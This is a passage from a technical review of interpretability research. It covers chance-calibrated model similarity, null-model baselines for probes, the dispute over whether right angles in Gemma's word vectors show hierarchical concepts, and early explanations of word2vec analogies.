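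(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, the similarity expected by chance is 0.2 for a width of 256, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. A researcher comparing wider and wider models would therefore see similarity rise even though the models have nothing in common.

Measured CKA can also be inflated when two models really do share part of their signal. In Gröger and colleagues' analysis of such pairs, if the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured value still approaches 1 as the models get wider.

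Agreement on neighbours is much less vulnerable to chance. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten nearest in the other, since there are 1,023 other inputs. The expected agreement is therefore about 1 percent, whatever the width.

The second effect comes from depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect. Gröger and colleagues prove that the best score's expected excess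 over the mean can't be more than a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ limits how widely their scores vary by chance. In their simulations of unrelated models, the best score rose with depth.

### Calibrating the best match

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched data:

1. Give the images to one model and the matching captions to the other. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest value.
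2. Shuffle the captions so that the images no longer match them. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recalculate all the similarities and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step, for example 200 times.
4. Put the 200 shuffled results and the real one in order from lowest to highest. The 191st of these 201 values is the threshold, τ, for a 5 percent significance level.
5. If the real result, T, is above the threshold, the calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

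Suppose two small models score 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, and two large ones score 0.84 with a threshold of 0.8. Both calibrated scores are 0.2, so the apparent increase with size is due to the threshold. The order of the steps also matters, because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best still tends to give deeper models higher scores.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the vision models:

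| Measure of similarity | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The global trend largely disappeared, but better language models still matched vision models more closely in which items were near each other. The match didn't extend to the exact distances between very close points. On a version of CKA sensitive to those distances, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

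These results concern the trend with ability. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance by both global and local measures. The guarantee behind the calibration also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If several images came from the same article, a researcher would have to shuffle whole articles, because images from one article, like tokens from one text, aren't independent samples.

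### Structure or distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the comparison had changed two things at once. Agreement on neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

Another measure of agreement between two models is the share of links that their minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the points, and for 1,024 points it has 1,023 links. For unrelated models, the expected share is 2/1,024, or about 0.2 percent, because each tree uses that fraction of all possible pairs of points. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models exceeded chance on this measure too, and agreement generally grew with model size.

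The researchers then made the score depend on how closely the lengths of the shared links matched. They weighted each link by exp(−|log ratio|/τ), where the ratio compares the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance (a different quantity from the threshold above). If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 but 0.39 for τ = 0.1. At these settings, agreement on the tree fell to 83 and 35 percent of its original value, and agreement on neighbours fell to 86 and 39 percent. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only reduce the score. The growth in agreement with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. This suggests that the models share which items are related rather than the distances between them.

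The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of the tree, which helps explain why the supposedly global measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with agreement on neighbours. The remaining links could still carry global information, but the overall score doesn't show how much they contribute. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

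In an October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in CKA. A calibrated maximum can hide similarity. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.6 with matching captions and 0.1 with shuffled ones, while another pair scores 0.7 either way. The best score is 0.7 in both cases, so the calibrated result is zero, even though the first pair is clearly similar. The version of CKA in the table's second row already corrects for much of the width effect, so a good part of its fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably comes from how the calibration treats the choice of layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, and the published numbers don't rule convergence out.

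### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of important input features and methods for finding circuits (small groups of components that carry out a task) have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

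- Estimation error, where the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or where the researcher runs many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Describing the circle of months with a single direction would be an example.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a researcher measures whether a probe can read a concept and concludes that the network computes it.

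The salmon itself was a case of estimation error, which standard statistics can fix. The other failures can persist with unlimited data.

The paper recommends testing a finding by applying the same method to many null networks. The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of null networks and k is the number that do at least as well as the real one. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

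In one test on 1,000 film reviews, linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance. But when the researchers fitted the same probes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. A likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word its own random vector. In BERT's 768 dimensions these vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their average preserves a lot of information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn to associate "terrible" with negative reviews.

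For parts of speech, only the middle layers give better probe results than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probe could have found about as much in the words themselves.

### Which question each null model answers

Null models differ in what they leave intact, so a finding that beats one rules out only the explanations that model represents. The table lists the main types the paper proposes.

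| Null model | What it leaves intact | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the method have found this pattern for meaningless labels? |
| Untrained weights | The architecture and the inputs | Did training produce the pattern? |
| Random weights in some layers only | The rest of the trained network, such as its word vectors | Do those layers add anything? |
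| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths and angles among the activations | Does the pattern depend on particular coordinates, or on how later layers read them? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | The architecture and the earlier part of training | When did the pattern appear? |

An experiment on geography shows why the choice of baseline matters. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and used linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. When the researchers kept these vectors but gave the later layers random weights, the last layer still explained about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers exceeded this by about 25 standard deviations of the random results, but improved only slightly on the word vectors. If the baseline were guessing, the whole score would seem to show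 that the layers had built a map of the world, even though the word vectors already accounted for most of it.

To test orthogonality, the researcher has to randomly rotate one concept's subspace and leave the other fixed, because rotating all the activations together preserves every angle. This gives the random-subspace baseline from the beginning of this section, adapted to the fixed subspace's real shape.

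Researchers can also use checkpoints saved during training to see which change came first. If a theorem attributes orthogonal directions to learning new combinations of concepts, but the directions become orthogonal long before the network handles such combinations, the attribution is doubtful. If the directions become orthogonal only afterward, that would be compatible with the attribution but wouldn't prove it.

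### Testing the measure on known overlap

To check that a measure finds structure when it is there, researchers need data whose structure they have set themselves, because a null model can't test this. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such data to study how language models represent words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb.

They subtracted the overall average from the average activation for a word in a given class, then split the remainder into three parts. The item part is shared by both uses of "walk", the class part is shared by all verbs, and the interaction is specific to "walk" as a verb. They measured the overlap between the item and class parts as the share of the item vectors' squared length that lies along the class direction. With two classes there is only one class direction, so the share expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions is 1/2,048,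 or about 0.0005.

Before relying on the measure, the researchers tested it on 252,000 sets of artificial activations built from parts of known size and orientation. They varied the noise, the number of words and the number of dimensions. When the item and class parts were independent, the measured overlap was close to chance or somewhat below it. When the researchers placed part of the class effect among the item directions, the measure detected the overlap in 89 percent of runs with 2,048 dimensions but only 9 percent of runs with 8. Failing to detect overlap in a narrow network would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

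The researchers also tested how well the method estimates the size of an interaction by setting that size themselves. When they set it to zero, the method falsely detected one about 5 percent of the time, as intended. When they set it to 10 percent of the total, the typical estimate was 10.1 percent. To keep noise from inflating the estimates, they split each word's occurrences in half and counted only what the two halves had in common.

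This check made a later result easier to interpret. The researchers trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction. On those languages, networks with a common nonlinear design still showed an interaction in 45 percent of runs at the largest width. Since the method's false-alarm rate is about 5 percent, most of these interactions must come from the networks.

In six pretrained language models, the overlap between the item and class parts was between 0.0033 and 0.0067, which is 4 to 13 times the chance level, so the two parts are reliably non-orthogonal. But removing the class direction leaves more than 99 percent of the item part, so they can be treated as orthogonal for many purposes. In contrast, 7 to 24 percent of the interaction lay in the space spanned by the other two parts, well above chance. A theorem that predicts orthogonal parts would therefore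 be a fair approximation for items and classes, but not for how the models represent particular combinations of them.

### Why beating chance doesn't confirm the theorem

Two models can beat chance while sharing very little structure. Suppose both divide 1,024 inputs into the same two equal groups, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model are random members of its group. The models would agree on about 2 percent of neighbours on average (10/511), compared with 1 percent for unrelated models. The standard deviation by chance is only about 0.1 percentage points. Their agreement would therefore be roughly ten standard deviations above chance, even though sharing one yes-or-no distinction is far from sharing a model of reality.

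The similarity between models may also come from the test data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that activations depend on the inputs as well as on the model, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all of the similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the reported agreement may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. Shuffling the captions can't distinguish the two, because it removes spurious links between images and captions as well as meaningful ones.

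An explanation can predict all of a network's behaviour without identifying its mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input to two components, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is active. A circuit containing only A or only B predicts every answer, and either would easily beat a random network. To discover that the network has two routes, a researcher has to switch off A and see that the answer doesn't change.

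The same applies to a theorem that derives orthogonal directions from independent concepts. Directions that are more orthogonal than in an untrained network show that training had an effect, but not that the effect came from independence, because training changes many other things too. A better null model would be a network trained the same way on data that violates only the independence assumption, such as text in which the concepts are strongly correlated. Jiang and colleagues' simulations with related concepts came close to this test, and the steps were still nearly orthogonal.

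## The dispute over hierarchical concepts in language models

A dispute over how language models represent concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" shows how much can depend on the choice of null model. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model represents general and specific concepts in an ideal way, the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". They found nearly this geometry in a real language model. Critics then found the same geometry for categories made of random words.

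### An inner product chosen to give right angles

The theorem relies on the causal inner product from an earlier paper, in which Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are a pair for male→female, and "king" and "roi" are a pair for English→French. A concept's direction is the average difference between the vectors of the words in its pairs. These are the word vectors of the last layer (also called unembeddings), and their inner products with the context vector determine the next-word probabilities.

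A causal inner product is any inner product under which causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions, so male→female and English→French are orthogonal under it by definition. The open questions are whether a given model has a causal inner product and how to calculate it.

An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable numbers. Making d concepts mutually orthogonal fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, which leaves d. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the rest, so they make the simplest choice. If concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the inner product of two vectors u and v is then

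uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. Using this inner product amounts to whitening. We stretch and squeeze the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated, then measure angles as usual.

Four words in a plane are enough to show the effect. Suppose the vocabulary is "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The step from male to female is (2, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). The inner product of the two steps under this inverse is 0, and whitening turns the four words into the corners of a square.

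Whitening gives any parallelogram of four words right angles. The right angle comes from the balanced vocabulary, so it is not evidence of how the network arranged the words. If the vocabulary lacked "reine", whitening would turn the other three words into an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the steps would be 60 degrees.

Real vocabularies are far larger than the number of dimensions, so the result isn't guaranteed. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. For every concept except thing→part, the steps between paired words lined up with a common direction better than the steps between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal after whitening, and the exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as those about verbs. The directions could also change the model's output. When the researchers added enough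 of the male→female direction to the context "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

### What the theorem says about animals and mammals

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural word pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not naming an animal. In the hierarchy paper, Park and colleagues therefore define such a concept by the set of words that belong to it. One concept is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

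The researchers require that adding the vector for "animal", v, to a context make animal words more likely without changing the odds of one animal against another. Adding v changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v · [g(dog) − g(cat)], where g(dog) and g(cat) are the word vectors, so this product must be zero. Every animal word must therefore have exactly the same inner product with v. By the same argument, all other words share a lower value, which we can set to zero by shifting the origin. The researchers choose the length of v so that its inner product with each animal word equals that length squared.

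The orthogonality follows from these values. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives a difference that has the same inner product with every mammal, a single lower one with all other animals, and zero with everything else. The difference is therefore a direction for turning other animals into mammals. The animal vector must not affect the choice between kinds of animal, so it is orthogonal to the difference.

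Similar arguments show that the animal vector and the step from "plant" to "animal" are both orthogonal to the step from "mammal" to "bird". More specific concepts have longer vectors. If the animal vector has length 3 and the step from "animal" to "mammal" has length 4, the mammal vector has length 5 by Pythagoras's theorem, and its cosine with the animal vector is 0.6.

Park and colleagues define the representation of a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, the convex hull of the alternatives' vectors. They also prove that if the model can assign any probabilities to the alternatives, their vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. If three vectors lay on a line instead, no movement along that line could make one alternative more likely without changing the odds between the other two.

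All this assumes that exact concept vectors exist. Park and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce them, and expect the inner products of real words to scatter around the ideal values. They don't prove how much the values can scatter before the right angles are lost, so the evidence for real models has to come from measurement.

### Measurements in Gemma

The main test used Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept vector by looking for a direction along which the category's words had a high average and little spread.

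The researchers fitted a vector to 70 percent of each category's words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. In most categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the words' vectors, held-out members scored close to 0. A made-up category could not pass this test, because knowing some of its members would not help to recognize the others.

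The test may be easier than it sounds. The word lists include plurals and capitalized forms, so a vector fitted to "dog" may only have to generalize to "Dogs". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would show how much this overlap affects the results.

The researchers also calculated what happens when someone adds a concept's direction to a context. The table gives the average change in log-odds across word pairs, with the standard deviation:

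| Direction added | Effect on that contrast | Effect on a contrast within one side |
|---|---|---|
| Plant→animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal→reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid→solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal→food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist→contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete→player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The side effects average close to zero but vary a lot from pair to pair. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile commonly rise or fall by a factor of about three. Steering the model with this direction would therefore change which animals it mentions, even though mammals as a whole don't become more likely relative to reptiles.

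These numbers also provide less independent support than an intervention usually does. The change in log-odds is the inner product of the added direction with the difference between two word vectors, so it is the same in every context. The calculation measures the same geometry again, with the words the researchers used to estimate the directions.

### The same pattern in nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories for which they thought the geometry should not appear. One set contained words for six emotions, including joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated words each. One of these began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The critics also replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

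In all three cases, the critics found much the same pictures as for animals. The nonsense categories formed a simplex, and so did the animal categories with untrained word vectors. Words for joy clustered around zero on the axis for sadness, although the critics had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.

These pictures are weaker evidence than they look, both for the critique and for the original claim. A commenter on the critique pointed out that mammal words are among those used to calculate the animal vector, so they will score high on both the animal and mammal axes whatever the network has learned. The same is true of the words in any nonsense category within a larger one.

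### Six tokens and an invented hierarchy

The critics' main argument is mathematical. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses the example of a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space. When a space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal and equally long. We can then choose coordinates in which a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on.

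Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". By the rules of the hierarchy paper, the concept vectors are

- blegg: (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- rube: (0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓)
- lant: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- nant: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The step from blegg to lant is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Its inner product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theorem predicts. The step from lant to nant, (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), is orthogonal to both the blegg vector and the step from rube to blegg. But the words have no meaning, and we never looked at how the network had arranged them before whitening.

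The same happens with any categories that fit inside one another. The average of N orthogonal unit vectors has an inner product of 1/N with each of them, and therefore also with itself and with the average of any subset. The difference between the subset's average and the full average therefore always has an inner product of zero with the full average. Park and colleagues' whitening also subtracts the average word vector, which leaves the six tokens about 102 degrees apart, but this inner product is still zero.

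Gemma's word vectors can't all be orthogonal because it has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.02, so the cancellation is still nearly exact for nested categories of unrelated words. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a right angle would be informative only if the measured cosines were clearly smaller than this chance level.

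The argument about polytopes is simpler. Four random vectors will almost never lie in a common plane, so they form a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron has only three dimensions and fills none of the volume of a 2,048-dimensional space, so a fifth random vector has practically no chance of falling inside it. In the same way, a random point in a room will almost never land on a given sheet of paper. The number of random categories needed before one is likely to fall among the others is astronomically large. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from finding that four kinds of animal form a tetrahedron.

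### The reply about joy and sadness

Park responded on the forum LessWrong to an earlier version of the critique, agreeing that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" but objecting to the emotion plot. The plot's caption was about the step between joy and sadness, but its axes came from the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so it included no estimate of the joy vector. Park estimated the joy and sadness vectors from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. The cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees rather than the claimed right angle.

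The original authors also argued in emails to the critics that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some contexts should make both more likely. A story about a last day at school is a plausible example. Under the strict requirement above, the sadness vector only separates sadness words from all other words, so a joy word should score zero on it, just as "toaster" should. The opposition between the two emotions appears in the step from one to the other, not in either vector alone.

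This defends the theory, but it makes the sadness vector less useful than some researchers might expect. Subtracting the vector from a context should make sadness words less likely, but shouldn't make joyful words more likely than unrelated words, such as those about kitchen appliances. Golechha and colleagues object that a transformation that makes opposites look orthogonal makes it impossible to steer in both directions. Researchers can still do so with the vector from one emotion to the other, provided they know in advance which two concepts to contrast.

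### Better controls

The revised paper adds the missing baselines. For each WordNet category, Park and colleagues calculated the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child, which should be zero. They repeated this with randomly chosen parents and with shuffled word vectors. They ran each test twice, estimating the vectors once from all the words and once from 70 percent of them, chosen at random and separately for each category.

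| Comparison | All words | Separate 70 percent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, true parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Real vectors, random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

The result for shuffled vectors with all words confirms the critics' main point that a hierarchy of unrelated words produces right angles as long as each child's words are a subset of its parent's. An appendix to the revised paper contains essentially the same proof as the six-token example, but with random vectors instead of exactly orthogonal ones.

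Separate samples break this nesting, because some of the words used for "mammal" are then missing from the sample for "animal". Suppose the shuffled vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the concept vectors are plain averages, and the child has 40 percent of its parent's words. The cosine should then be 0 when we use all the words and about −0.21 when each category has its own 70 percent sample. The second value is close to the one Park and colleagues measured, so nesting seems to explain it fully.

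Real word vectors stay near zero in the same test, probably because animal words share a large component, so it matters little which words end up in which sample. This is evidence of real structure that whitening or high dimensions alone can't explain, because the shuffled vectors were also whitened and high-dimensional.

The comparison with random parents is weaker evidence. In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly orthogonal, so subtracting the first from the second gives a vector whose cosine with the first is about −0.71. We would therefore expect a result far from zero for any two unrelated categories. The comparison shows that near-orthogonality between random vectors isn't enough to satisfy the theorem, but a true parent and child would pass this test merely because they share words.

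The revised paper also compares the vectors for sibling categories, such as "mammal" and "bird". In Gemma, these vectors have a substantial positive cosine, and categories that are further apart in WordNet tend to be less similar. With shuffled vectors, siblings are nearly orthogonal. The vectors for lant and nant in the six-token example are also orthogonal, even though the invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly. Since the theorem doesn't guarantee similarity between siblings and shuffled vectors don't reproduce it, this similarity is better evidence of a hierarchy than the right angles that started the dispute.

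The choice of inner product still matters. When Park and colleagues centred the word vectors but didn't whiten them, the right angles between parents and steps disappeared. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar to those for Gemma. In both models the method applies only to the last layer, and the researchers leave the geometry of the other layers open.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Even if the structure is real, its cause may differ from the one in the proof. Park and colleagues start from the requirement that a concept vector should change one concept and leave others alone. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from how often words occur near each other.

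They use the matrix from the theory of the circle of months. An entry in this matrix is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. They assume, as an idealization, that each entry depends only on the distance between its two words in WordNet and shrinks as that distance grows. This holds on average in Wikipedia, where the mean entry for words t steps apart is about 1.97e^(−1.235t), so each extra step reduces the mean by about 70 percent.

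Nava and Wyart prove that the leading eigenvectors then follow the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In a small example tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted formula, the largest eigenvalue is 3.5, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The next is 2.7, and its eigenvector separates the plant branch from the animal branch. The next two are both 1.8, and their eigenvectors make the finer divisions, separating flower from tree and bird from fish.

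Because these two are equal, a little noise can mix their eigenvectors freely, so the researchers compared subspaces instead of single directions.

This prediction is much more specific than predicting a right angle. To test it, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words, and measured how well the leading eigenvectors of the real word vectors matched the predicted ones. They compared the results with those from two kinds of shuffling.

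- **Global shuffle:** every word gets the vector of a random word from the whole vocabulary. Beating this baseline shows that the vectors carry information about meaning, but 15 words about living things might beat it just by being on the same topic.
- **Shuffle within the tree:** the same 15 vectors stay in the tree but change places. All the similarities among them remain, so only a correct arrangement can beat this baseline.

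Word2vec-type vectors calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts matched the predictions better than both baselines, and so did Gemma's word vectors. The result for Gemma also held without whitening, as long as the researchers subtracted the average vector, so the critics' explanation doesn't apply to it. With smaller trees of seven words, the researchers could use 144 starting words, and the match still beat the stricter baseline for most of them. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, perhaps partly because the researchers gave these models single words without context.

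Nava and Wyart then repeated the test of parents and steps on artificial vectors calculated from their formula. The cosines were again close to zero, and random parents again gave values far from zero. But the right angles were not exact, even without noise. For example, in a category of three words, "animal", "bird" and "fish", if concept vectors are plain averages, the step from the category to "bird" has a cosine of −0.04 with the category's vector, an angle of 92.5 degrees. This is because "bird" is two links from "fish" in the hierarchy, while "animal" is only one link from either, so "bird" is slightly less typical of the category than its average member. Park and colleagues treat such a deviation as an imperfection in the model, whereas the co-occurrence theory predicts it.

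Nobody has yet used these small deviations to decide between the accounts. Nava and Wyart conclude that function doesn't drive the geometry, but their results show only that co-occurrence is enough to produce it. The artificial vectors come from a formula based on WordNet distances, so they contain the hierarchy from the start. The theory also doesn't cover how a transformer learns. A stronger test would be to train language models on text altered to change how often related words occur together, and see whether the geometry changes accordingly.

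### Languages that are only partly separable

In *When Language Representations Interact* (June 2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues accept the critics' point and use it. They applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and estimated a direction from translated words for each of the 28 language pairs.

Directions that share a language should overlap. Even if all eight languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, English→French and English→German would have a cosine of 0.5, because both start from English. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they looked at which pairs deviated from orthogonality.

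The deviations from right angles followed the relationships between languages. The direction for Italian→Portuguese partly separated French texts from Spanish ones, although it was estimated from neither language, but the directions for male→female and German→English hardly separated them. Random scatter would not produce this pattern, so the deviations are better evidence about the models than the right angles are.

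It is less clear what the models have learned about these languages. Related languages share many spellings, and the researchers used only words that are single tokens, so some of the overlap may come from similar or identical tokens. They acknowledge that translations only approximate words that differ in language alone. They also report that the four languages of each family form a shape like a simplex, but four random vectors would do so too. Closely related languages are nearer to each other within that shape, which is more informative.

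Such overlaps could matter when a company monitors or steers a model in one language and assumes that the others are unaffected. The practical effect is uncertain, because adding a language direction changed the odds of individual words as expected but gave only limited control over the text the models produced.

### What is left of the original claim

The theorem is correct, and none of the critics dispute the proof, but the measured right angles don't establish that the model represents hierarchies. When categories are nested, the angles are nearly as close to 90 degrees for shuffled word vectors as for real ones, so observing them barely changes the odds that the model has learned a hierarchy. The same is true of polytopes with a handful of corners.

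The evidence for a hierarchical signal in the last layer is nevertheless good. Real categories keep their right angles when the estimates use separate samples of words, sibling categories resemble each other, and words within a tree fit the hierarchy better than the same words shuffled. This signal doesn't require the exact concept vectors that the proof assumes, and word co-occurrence alone may explain it. The proof's explanation is that the geometry exists because it lets the model change one concept without disturbing others. That remains possible, but no evidence favours it over co-occurrence.

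## Earlier interpretability claims misled by idealized assumptions

In the hierarchy dispute, right angles seemed to confirm a theorem until critics found the same angles using random words. Five earlier claims had similar problems. Each involved an idealized assumption, but in most cases the main problem was not that the assumption was false.

### Word analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors from their program word2vec could solve analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". Many researchers concluded that a relation such as male→female corresponds to the same vector difference for every pair of words it links. Several groups looked for a mathematical explanation of this pattern, because word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other.

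Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, modelled a text as having a topic vector that drifts slowly at random. As in Jiang and colleagues' model, a word's probability depends exponentially on an inner product, here between the word's vector and the topic vector. They made the idealized assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. It follows that the inner product of two word vectors, divided by the number of dimensions, roughly equals the words' pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence in Huh and colleagues' argument.

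This formula was too inaccurate to explain the analogies by itself. Its average error on real text was 17 percent, and the best answer to an analogy often beats the second best by less than that. Arora and colleagues therefore used the whole vocabulary. They assumed that, for any other word, the ratio of its probability of appearing near "king" to its probability of appearing near "queen" is roughly the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". Each word then gives one equation for the step. With their 68,430 words and, say, 300 dimensions, there are 228 equations for every unknown, so most of the error cancels. The theorem shows that this reduces the relative error by a factor of about √228, or 15, provided that the errors don't line up with the main directions of the word vectors.

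The researchers also stated weaker conditions that are enough for the proof, and checked two of them. The first is that the sum used to convert the exponentials into probabilities should be nearly the same for every topic. For most of 1,000 random topics, it was within 10 percent of the average. The second is that the word vectors should be spread out enough in every direction. Their spread in the narrowest direction was about a third of the typical spread, which the researchers considered close enough.

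The assumption that word vectors are evenly spread is false for some commonly used vectors. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found that vectors from one version of word2vec occupy a narrow cone. Arora and colleagues' flatness check had not revealed this, because vectors can share a large component and still vary in every direction.

*Skip-Gram* (Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney, 2017) proves, without any assumption about the spread of the vectors, that if all words are equally frequent, the vector with the same meaning as a set of words is exactly the sum of their vectors. If "king" means "man" plus "royal" and "queen" means "woman" plus "royal", the analogy follows by subtraction. In real text, however, the most common word is roughly a thousand times as frequent as the thousandth. The paper calls its assumption "not realistic" and proves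 that the general rule for combining words is nonlinear. It also notes that adding vectors worked better in Mikolov's experiments when the training text was altered to make word frequencies more equal. By Laymon's criterion, this improvement supports the theory even though its assumption is false.

The test that had made the analogies famous was a more serious problem. Standard programs exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction. For questions like "king" − "man" + "woman", the nearest word was then the starting word ("king") in 93 percent of cases and the added word ("woman") in another 5 percent.

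The restriction hides large errors, because the answer can be correct even when the steps between words are far from parallel. Suppose the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" have the same length but differ in direction by 80 degrees. Adding the first step to "king" gives a point one step-length from "king" and 1.29 step-lengths from "queen", so "king" is nearer, as it is whenever the angle exceeds 60 degrees. If "king" is excluded, the answer is "queen" unless some other word is closer.

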